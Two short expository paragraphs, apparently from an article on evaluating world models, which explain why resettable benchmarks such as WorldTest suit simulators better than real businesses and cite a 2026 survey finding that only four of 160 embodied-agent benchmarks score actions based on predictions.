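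WorldTest is hard to use outside a simulator because the evaluator must be able to reset the environment and change its rules. An evaluator usually can't do either with a real business. The evaluator could wait for a change such as a supplier closing, but each agent would then face different events at different times. Forecasts can be scored without controlling events, so they are usually the more practical choice for real businesses.

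Some robot controllers turn camera images and instructions directly into movements and cannot write a forecast. An evaluator can still fill an empty mug with water and see whether the robot carries it differently. Tests that connect prediction with action are rare in this field. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents, many of them simulated, and found that 113 score task success, 43 score predictions that nobody acts on, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the result.
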